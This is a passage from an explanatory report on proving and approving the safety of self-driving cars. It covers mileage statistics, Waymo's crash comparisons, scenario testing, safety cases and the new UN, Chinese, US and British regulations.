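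Engineers can answer part of this objection by choosing better places for fail-safe paths to end. Pek and Althoff require a safe final state, such as a standstill in a designated stopping area. On a motorway, the path can end with a verified cruise control following the traffic, so the car doesn't have to stop. Goal-aware RSS can bring the car to the shoulder, but this requires proof of a longer sequence of manoeuvres: finding a gap, changing lanes and then stopping. Each step adds assumptions about the drivers in the lanes the car crosses.

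None of these fallbacks covers the Cruise accident in San Francisco. The proof by induction assumes that the car starts in a safe state, but that car had already hit a pedestrian when it began to pull over. The proof no longer applies after a collision, so engineers need a separate rule for what the car should do then.

### What companies have published

Mobileye has published the formulas and proofs behind RSS, but an outsider still needs to know which values a particular car uses in those formulas and what the car does when a check fails.

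The safety layers that Waymo, Nvidia and Wayve describe are harder to assess. Waymo's may contain a trained network, and Wayve has not publicly explained how its layer works. Nvidia's pairing of a classical planner with a learned one resembles Simplex, but it provides Simplex's guarantee only if the classical planner always has a safe path and the arbitration layer switches to it in time.

Other carmakers have supported research on such checks. BMW helped fund the study by Pek and colleagues, and Mazda discussed practical safety problems with Kobayashi and colleagues. TUM's *Formal Methods for Active Trajectory Verification* describes a project with Ford to verify the paths planned by a "virtual driver" while the car is moving. This work shows industry interest, but it doesn't establish that any of these companies uses a proven check in cars on sale. Hu and colleagues still list certified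 safety verification as a direction for future research on learned planners.

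## Road mileage, safety cases and approval without proof

Robotaxis carry passengers every day, although nobody has proved that their planners are safe. Developers and regulators rely instead on miles driven, tests of chosen situations, and written arguments about what this evidence shows.

### What a clean record can show

The statistics for test runs without a failure also work for miles without a death. If deaths occur at random at a steady rate of $\lambda$ per mile, the chance that a fleet drives $n$ miles without one is

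$$e^{-\lambda n}$$

A dangerous fleet could also be lucky for a while. Statisticians usually rule out any rate that would have given a clean record less than 5% of the time. The highest rate that remains possible is therefore

$$e^{-\lambda n}=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad \lambda=\frac{\ln 20}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

If a fleet drives 100 million miles without a death, engineers can say with 95% confidence that its death rate is below three per 100 million miles. American drivers had a lower rate in 2013, at 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with the same confidence that it at least matches them, a fleet would need to drive $3/(1.09\times10^{-8})$, or about 275 million, miles without a death. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research institute RAND published this figure in *Driving to Safety* (2016) and calculated that 100 test cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5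 years to cover that distance.

A single death raises the distance to about 435 million miles, because the limit is then 4.74 divided by $n$ instead of 3.

Other published estimates range from slightly less than 275 million miles to more than a hundred times as much, mainly because they answer different questions:

| Distance | Human rate or target | What the distance would show |
|---|---|---|
| 255 million miles | About 1.18 deaths per 100 million miles | With no deaths, that the car is no worse than the average driver |
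| 275 million miles | 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles | The same |
| 6.62 billion km (4.1 billion miles) | One fatal crash per 662 million km | That the car is better than human drivers, if it is really twice as safe and has average luck |
| 8.8 billion miles | 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles | The car's death rate to within 20% |
| 30 billion miles | One death per billion hours | That the car is about a thousand times safer than human drivers |

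The first two rows use the same formula with death rates from different years. The third comes from *The Release of Autonomous Vehicles* (2016) by Walther Wachenfeld and Hermann Winner, who studied German motorways. Over 6.62 billion kilometres, human drivers would average ten fatal crashes, and a system twice as safe would average five. A system only as safe as human drivers would have five or fewer about 7% of the time, so this is roughly the shortest distance that could distinguish the two systems.

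Kalra and Paddock also calculated that measuring the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles of driving. The relative uncertainty of a count of $k$ deaths is about $1.96/\sqrt{k}$, so reducing it to 20% takes 96 deaths, the number expected over that distance at the human rate.

The largest figure comes from Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, who estimated that human driving causes about one death per million hours and argued that society would expect automated cars to be a thousand times safer. That target is one death per billion hours, or 30 billion miles at 30 mph. Driving a billion hours without a death would not meet the 95% standard, because a car that only just missed the target would still do this more than a third of the time. Meeting the standard would take three billion hours without a death. The target is also a prediction about what the public will accept, and the required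 distance would be shorter if the public accepted a higher death rate.

### What Waymo's miles show

Waymo publishes a running comparison between its driverless cars and human drivers in the same areas. The edition covering the period to the end of June 2026 includes 271 million miles in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It counts every crash that involved a Waymo car, regardless of fault, and sets the total against the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance. The last two columns below follow from Waymo's percentages and differences:

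| Type of crash | Waymo's reduction | Human drivers, implied | Waymo, implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 82% (841 fewer) | About 1,025 | About 185 |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 82% (357 fewer) | About 435 | About 80 |
| Serious injury or death | 95% (55 fewer) | About 58 | About 3 |

The 95% reduction is based on only about three crashes, but it is still strong evidence. With three crashes observed, the 95% upper confidence limit on the expected number is just under eight, so the true reduction would be at least 86% if the human benchmark is right.

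The evidence on deaths alone is much weaker. At the national rate of 1.09, human drivers would have had about three deaths over this distance. A record with no deaths would almost have met the 275-million-mile test, but in January 2025 a speeding car in San Francisco ran into vehicles waiting at a traffic light, including an empty Waymo, and a person in another vehicle died. Nobody blames the Waymo, but a count that ignores fault includes the crash. The national rate is also a rough comparison for a fleet in a few cities, because death rates differ severalfold between types of road.

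The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, compared about 50 million of Waymo's driverless miles with 222 billion human miles in the same places and years, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports 1.28 police-reportable crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. In Austin, however, Waymo's rate was higher than the human rate. The study covered driving only through 2024, and Waymo didn't open to the public in Austin until 2025, so the result there is probably based on few miles.

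Insurance claims provide a separate check. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a comparison over 25.3 million miles in which Waymo had 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for bodily injury than human drivers. The reductions were still 86% and 90% against recent cars with modern driver assistance, which largely answers Koopman and Widen's worry that automated cars might look safe only because they have newer equipment. However, the research was a collaboration between Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re, according to Quartz (2026).

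Another objection is that Waymo's cars are often empty. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that nearly half of the miles Waymo drives in California are without a passenger. An empty car has no occupants to injure, so its injury rate per mile falls even if it crashes just as often. This must account for some of the difference, though probably not most of it. The Insurance Institute counted crashes rather than injuries, and Waymo's own figures to March 2026 show 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, whose risk doesn't depend on whether the car has passengers.

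The record is also better evidence about some decisions than others. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) describes an earlier analysis that sorted crashes over 56.7 million Waymo miles into eleven types. The largest reduction was in crashes between vehicles at intersections, where decisions such as the left turn on the way to the hospital matter. Crash counts can't show how much of this reduction came from better choices and how much from seeing in all directions at once.

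Most of the evidence comes from mapped city streets. An earlier edition of Waymo's comparison used human benchmarks for surface streets, which are of little use for judging freeway driving. In November 2026, California called Waymo's cars an "imminent hazard" on freeways after repeated incidents at roadworks, and the company paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, according to Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*. The regulator's decision is consistent with the low crash total, because a planner can be much safer than a human overall and still handle an uncommon kind of situation badly, with little effect on the total.

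### Miles driven by older software

A fleet's total combines miles from many versions of its software. The Insurance Institute's 50 million miles were driven before the August 2025 release that made Waymo's cars pass stopped school buses, so even a perfect record over those miles would not show whether that release was safe.

How quickly a fleet can test a new software version depends on the kind of harm being measured. Waymo had recorded 170.7 million miles in four metropolitan areas by the end of 2025 and about 263 million in the same areas six months later, an increase of roughly 15 million a month. Over 15 million miles, human drivers would have about 57 injury crashes, three crashes with serious injuries and 0.16 deaths. One month of driving with a new version is therefore enough to detect a large rise in ordinary injuries, but barely enough to draw any conclusion about serious ones.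 For deaths, the fleet would take about 18 months to reach 275 million miles, and by then Waymo would have changed the software again.

Pooling mileage across software versions is reasonable if each version is a small improvement on the last. A manufacturer would have to show that each update had only small effects, which is difficult for a learned planner. A count of crashes would have missed the school-bus problem, because the cars hit nobody.

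A new city raises a similar difficulty. When a fleet moves into different conditions, insurers can give its old record only partial weight in setting a price, because miles driven in Phoenix sunshine, for example, aren't a sample of driving in Boston snow.

### Testing chosen situations

Engineers don't have to wait for a dangerous situation to occur. In scenario-based testing, they describe a type of situation, such as a pedestrian stepping out between parked vans, and vary its details: the car's speed, the distance, the pedestrian's pace, the light. They can run the variations in a simulator or stage them on a track. If $s$ stands for a type of situation, the overall crash rate is

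$$\text{crashes per mile}=\sum_s (\text{occurrences of } s \text{ per mile})\times P(\text{crash}\mid s)$$

Suppose a pedestrian steps out in this way once in 100,000 miles, and engineers stage 3,000 such events without the car hitting anyone. By the 3/$n$ rule, the chance of a hit is below one in 1,000 per event, so this situation causes less than one crash per 100 million miles. It would take 300 million miles of ordinary driving to show the same thing.

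The saving depends on the number of occurrences per mile, which must be measured in real traffic and changes with the planner's behaviour. The staged pedestrians must also resemble real ones. Both can be partly checked, for example by comparing the staged events with recordings from the same streets.

Situations missing from the list are harder to deal with, because they add nothing to the sum however dangerous they are. Engineers can estimate how often they will occur with a statistical rule called the Good–Turing estimate. If engineers sort the unusual situations from a million miles into types, and 40 types have occurred exactly once, they should expect about 40 occurrences of new types in the next million miles, or one every 25,000 miles. The estimate doesn't measure how dangerous the new types will be, and few of them may matter. The engineers can then keep driving, broaden the list's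 types, or restrict the operational design domain (ODD) until new types are rare enough.

Regulators increasingly examine manufacturers' lists of scenarios. Under the new United Nations rules, authorities will audit a manufacturer's scenario analysis to see whether it covers reasonably foreseeable conditions, according to Inside Global Tech (2026), a law firm's blog. A UN task force on sharing scenario information is due to hold its first meeting on 17 December 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Sharing would help because one company may have already listed a scenario that another has missed.

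### A safety case for passing parked vans

No single test or mileage figure covers a whole vehicle, so manufacturers combine their evidence in a safety case. Each part of the case contains a claim, an argument that breaks it into smaller claims, and evidence for each smaller claim.

Take the claim "the car will not hit a pedestrian who steps out from behind a parked vehicle 12 metres or more ahead". The argument is that a car travelling at 30 km/h stops in 8.5 metres, provided three smaller claims are true:

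| Smaller claim | Evidence | Objection |
|---|---|---|
| The car never passes parked vehicles at more than 30 km/h | A proof about the speed check, and driving logs | The check needs perception to recognise the parked vehicles |
| It starts braking within half a second | 3,000 staged events with no late reaction | The dummies may be easier to recognise than real children |
| It brakes at 8 m/s² or more | Brake tests | A wet road may allow only 4 m/s² |

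The objection about wet roads defeats the argument as it stands, because a car braking at 4 m/s² needs 12.8 metres to stop. The manufacturer could repair the argument by lowering the speed to 28 km/h on wet roads, which shortens the stopping distance to 11.5 metres. The argument would then need a further claim, that the car can detect when the road is wet.

The evidence about reaction time is also too weak to support the claim that the car never reacts late. After 3,000 events without a late reaction, a rate above one in 1,000 is unlikely, but the rate may not be zero. On a dry road, though, the car stops 3.5 metres short, so it could react about 0.4 seconds late and still not hit anyone.

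The main attraction of a safety case is that someone who disagrees with the argument can see exactly which line to dispute. A safety case can also include both a mathematical proof and a track test without treating them as the same kind of evidence. In this example, the proof about the speed check supports one of the three claims, and measurements support the other two.

Several documents describe what a full safety case should contain. UL 4600, a standard that UL first published in 2020, is the best known for vehicles without a human driver. It lists topics the safety case must address and common mistakes, and it requires an independent assessment. It sets no minimum mileage or pass mark, and it leaves the choice of technology and methods to the developer. Developers must also define safety performance indicators, which are measurements that show when a claim is no longer true. For the parked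 vans, one indicator could be how many times per month a car in service passed a van at more than 30 km/h.

The University of York's guidance on the safety assurance of autonomous systems in complex environments (SACE, 2022) sets out an eight-stage process. Developers first describe where the system will operate and which scenarios could be hazardous there. They then define a safe way of operating and derive requirements and a design from it. The remaining stages cover failures, what happens when the system leaves its intended context, and verification. This order suits tactical decisions because developers have to ask how the car should behave near parked vans before asking whether a component might fail. A companion document from York covers machine-learning components.

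MISRA, an industry group known for its rules on writing car software, published guidelines in 2019 that covered only the safety argument required by ISO 26262. Its *Safety assurance argument context for automated driving* (2024) is broader. It treats the vehicle as part of a transport service, with claims that range from development and manufacturing to operation and decommissioning.

*Assessing a Safety Case* proposes scoring each claim in a safety case on whether the developer has a written process that supports it and whether the developer has followed that process. A third score rates the state of the evidence. For the staged pedestrians, an assessor would look for a test procedure and then for records showing that staff had followed it. The scores are intended mainly for a company's internal decisions. They make the judgement more orderly, but an assessor could still give full marks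 to a well-documented test that used the wrong dummies.

Safety cases can also create false confidence. In 2006, a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe and had missed the danger that destroyed it. A car company under pressure to meet a launch date could make the same assumption. An independent assessor reduces the risk, especially one who looks for reasons to reject each claim.

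### The United Nations rules

The rules that a United Nations forum adopted on 24 June 2026 make the safety case central. They consist of two texts with matching technical requirements. According to GlobalAutoRegs, UN Regulation 185 is for countries that use type approval, and Global Technical Regulation 26 is for a wider group that includes the United States and China.

A manufacturer first needs a safety management system, a set of procedures for finding, reducing and following up risks throughout the vehicle's life. Internal and external auditors check it periodically. Assessing the organisation makes sense because the software will keep changing after approval, and the authority can't inspect every change.

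The manufacturer must then use evidence from simulation, test tracks and public roads to show that the system is free of unreasonable risk. It must also show that its tests are credible. If a simulated car stops in 8.5 metres and the real one takes 9.3 metres on the track, the simulator understates the stopping distance by nearly a tenth, and the manufacturer has to correct it or allow for the difference. Sidley notes that authorities can ask for demonstrations and further tests.

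After approval, the manufacturer monitors its cars, reports safety-relevant events to the authorities and uses these events to update its list of hazards. Cars also have to record data on how the automated system performed.

The driving requirements contain no numbers. Sidley quotes one requirement from the draft: "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision". RSS has a similar aim but adds formulas that define when a car has caused a collision, while the UN text leaves that to the manufacturer's argument and the authority's judgement.

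Relying less on fixed tests is an advantage with learned planners, because a developer could train a network on a published list of 50 test situations until it passed them all, without improving how it handles situations not on the list. But approval then depends heavily on the authority's skill and strictness. Under the 1958 agreement, a car approved in one participating country can go on sale in the others without further checks, as AFP explains in The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). A lenient authority could therefore affect road safety in other countries.

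Press reports give different dates for when the rules take effect. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* said they were expected to enter into force in roughly a month, while the secretary of the responsible UN working party told AFP it would be January 2027. For Regulation 185, the date should be about 30 January 2027, because the official notice from the United Nations (2026) is dated 30 July 2026 and starts a six-month period for objections. The regulation is adopted and enters into force at the end of that period unless at least 13 of the 62 parties to the agreement (more than a fifth) object. That many objections are unlikely, since AFP reports that more than half of the parties took part in the June vote and all of those that did voted in favour.

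As of early December 2026, Regulation 185 is not yet in force. The forum established the Global Technical Regulation in June, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026), but it binds no manufacturer until a country writes it into national law. In the European Union, Regulation 185 also has to appear in the Official Journal, according to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2026). The European Union already has a regulation for fully automated vehicles, which combines performance tests with documents showing that the system is free of unreasonable risk.

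Experts are to deliver draft amendments to the UN rules by January 2028 and final ones by January 2029. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), the FIA, the international federation of motoring organisations, describes the rules as the beginning of a framework rather than "the definitive validation of this technology".

A UN document on artificial intelligence in vehicles, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, treats a retrained system as a new version that the manufacturer must validate, verify and assess again before sending it to cars. Networks may not continue learning while they drive, so the system stays fixed between updates and evidence about a version still applies to the cars that run it. It is harder to decide how much of the old evidence a manufacturer may reuse for the next version, and the answer largely determines what an update costs.

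### China, the United States and Britain

National systems differ mainly in how much the authorities check before a car goes on sale:

| | Status in late 2026 | Checks before sale | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 185 | Due in force about 30 January 2027 | By a type-approval authority | Management system, safety case, tests |
| China | Mandatory for new types from 1 July 2027 | By the government, with outside testers | Company review, safety dossier, tests |
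| United States | No federal safety rule for automated driving as of May 2026 | By the manufacturer itself | Crash reports and investigations after sale |
| Britain | Act passed in 2024, full scheme planned for 2027 | By the government | Test of safe and lawful driving |

China published its mandatory standard, GB 44721-2026, on 30 July, replacing a voluntary standard from 2024. It covers level 3 and level 4 systems in passenger and goods vehicles, but not automated parking. From July 2028, it will also apply to vehicle types already on the market.

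Like the UN rules, the Chinese rules require a management system and a safety dossier. Xiao and Ge (2026) report in *China Unveils First Mandatory Standards for L3, L4 Autonomous Driving* that the dossier must describe the system's functions and architecture, the risks it creates and the measures against them. A 17-page appendix sets out the details. But China emphasizes outside tests more. SESEC's *China Issues First Mandatory Standard for L3/L4 Automated Driving System* describes three layers of checks: authorities review the company, audit the dossier and have a third party confirm the results in simulation, on a proving ground and on the road. The test scenarios reflect Chinese traffic.

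The standard is also more specific about some tactical decisions. When a car has to end a drive early, it must be capable of changing lanes and should aim to stop at the roadside without blocking traffic. Stopping in its own lane is acceptable only if a severe failure makes the roadside unsafe to reach. An assessor can test this requirement much more directly than "free of unreasonable risk". Stopping at the roadside might still be the wrong choice in an unforeseen situation, such as when the roadside is full of people.

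US law requires federal safety standards to be specific and objective. A safety case fits this system badly because it depends on an assessor's judgement. NHTSA, the federal regulator, asked for public comments on the draft UN text in its *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026). Countries in the 1998 agreement are expected to start incorporating a new regulation into national law or explain in writing why they can't. Sidley thought in March that the United States would "almost certainly" not adopt the text as law, although the text might influence American regulators and companies.

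NHTSA has planned new guidance on automated driving and allowed Zoox, a robotaxi company, to deploy a vehicle that doesn't meet some ordinary standards, according to AAMVA's *2026 Federal Rules & Regulation* (2026). A bill in Congress, the SELF DRIVE Act, would replace differing state rules with a federal framework. For now, the states have considerable power, as California showed in November. American regulators mostly act after something has gone wrong, with investigations, recalls and restrictions. As a result, companies can introduce new software quickly, and the first good evidence of a bad decision often comes from a public road.

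Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires automated cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and makes a company legally answerable for how each approved car drives. The government planned to have the full scheme working in the second half of 2027, with pilot services before then. *In use monitoring of AVs Safety Monitoring Framework*, from the research organisation TRL, had earlier proposed a way to link approval to later monitoring. A regulator would set minimum monitoring requirements, and the manufacturer would add any measurements needed to check the claims in its safety case. For the parked vans, the manufacturer would record the speed of every pass, because its safety argument depends on that speed.

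### Whether anyone requires a proof

None of these systems appears to require a formal proof of driving decisions. The UN rules require claims, arguments and evidence but no particular technology, and Xiao and Ge don't list a proof among the contents of the Chinese dossier. UL 4600 leaves the choice of methods open. Even at its strictest levels, ISO 26262 recommends formal verification but doesn't require it.

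Regulators have good reasons not to require proof. To demand proof that a vehicle meets the UN requirement not to cause collisions, a regulator would have to define "cause" mathematically and choose values for how other people drive. Current tools could not verify the large learned planners now on the road, so companies would have to rely on a proven check around the planner. Such a rule might be worthwhile, but it would favour one kind of design, and the UN text is meant to be neutral between technologies. It could also push companies to prove whatever was easiest to prove, and a proof about following distances would not have helped in the school bus cases.

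Regulators could avoid most of these problems by requiring proof only for safety-case claims that the car "always" or "never" does something, since no number of miles or tests can justify those words. In the parked-van example, they would require proof for the speed check but not for the reaction time. Such a claim could suit the American system quite well, because a maximum speed past parked vehicles is specific and objective, unlike a safety case.

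An authority would also need people who could check a proof. Software can verify each step, but an engineer must check the model and assumptions. That engineer needs to know, for example, how the car brakes on wet leaves and how children behave outside a school, and needs enough time to compare this with what the manufacturer assumed.
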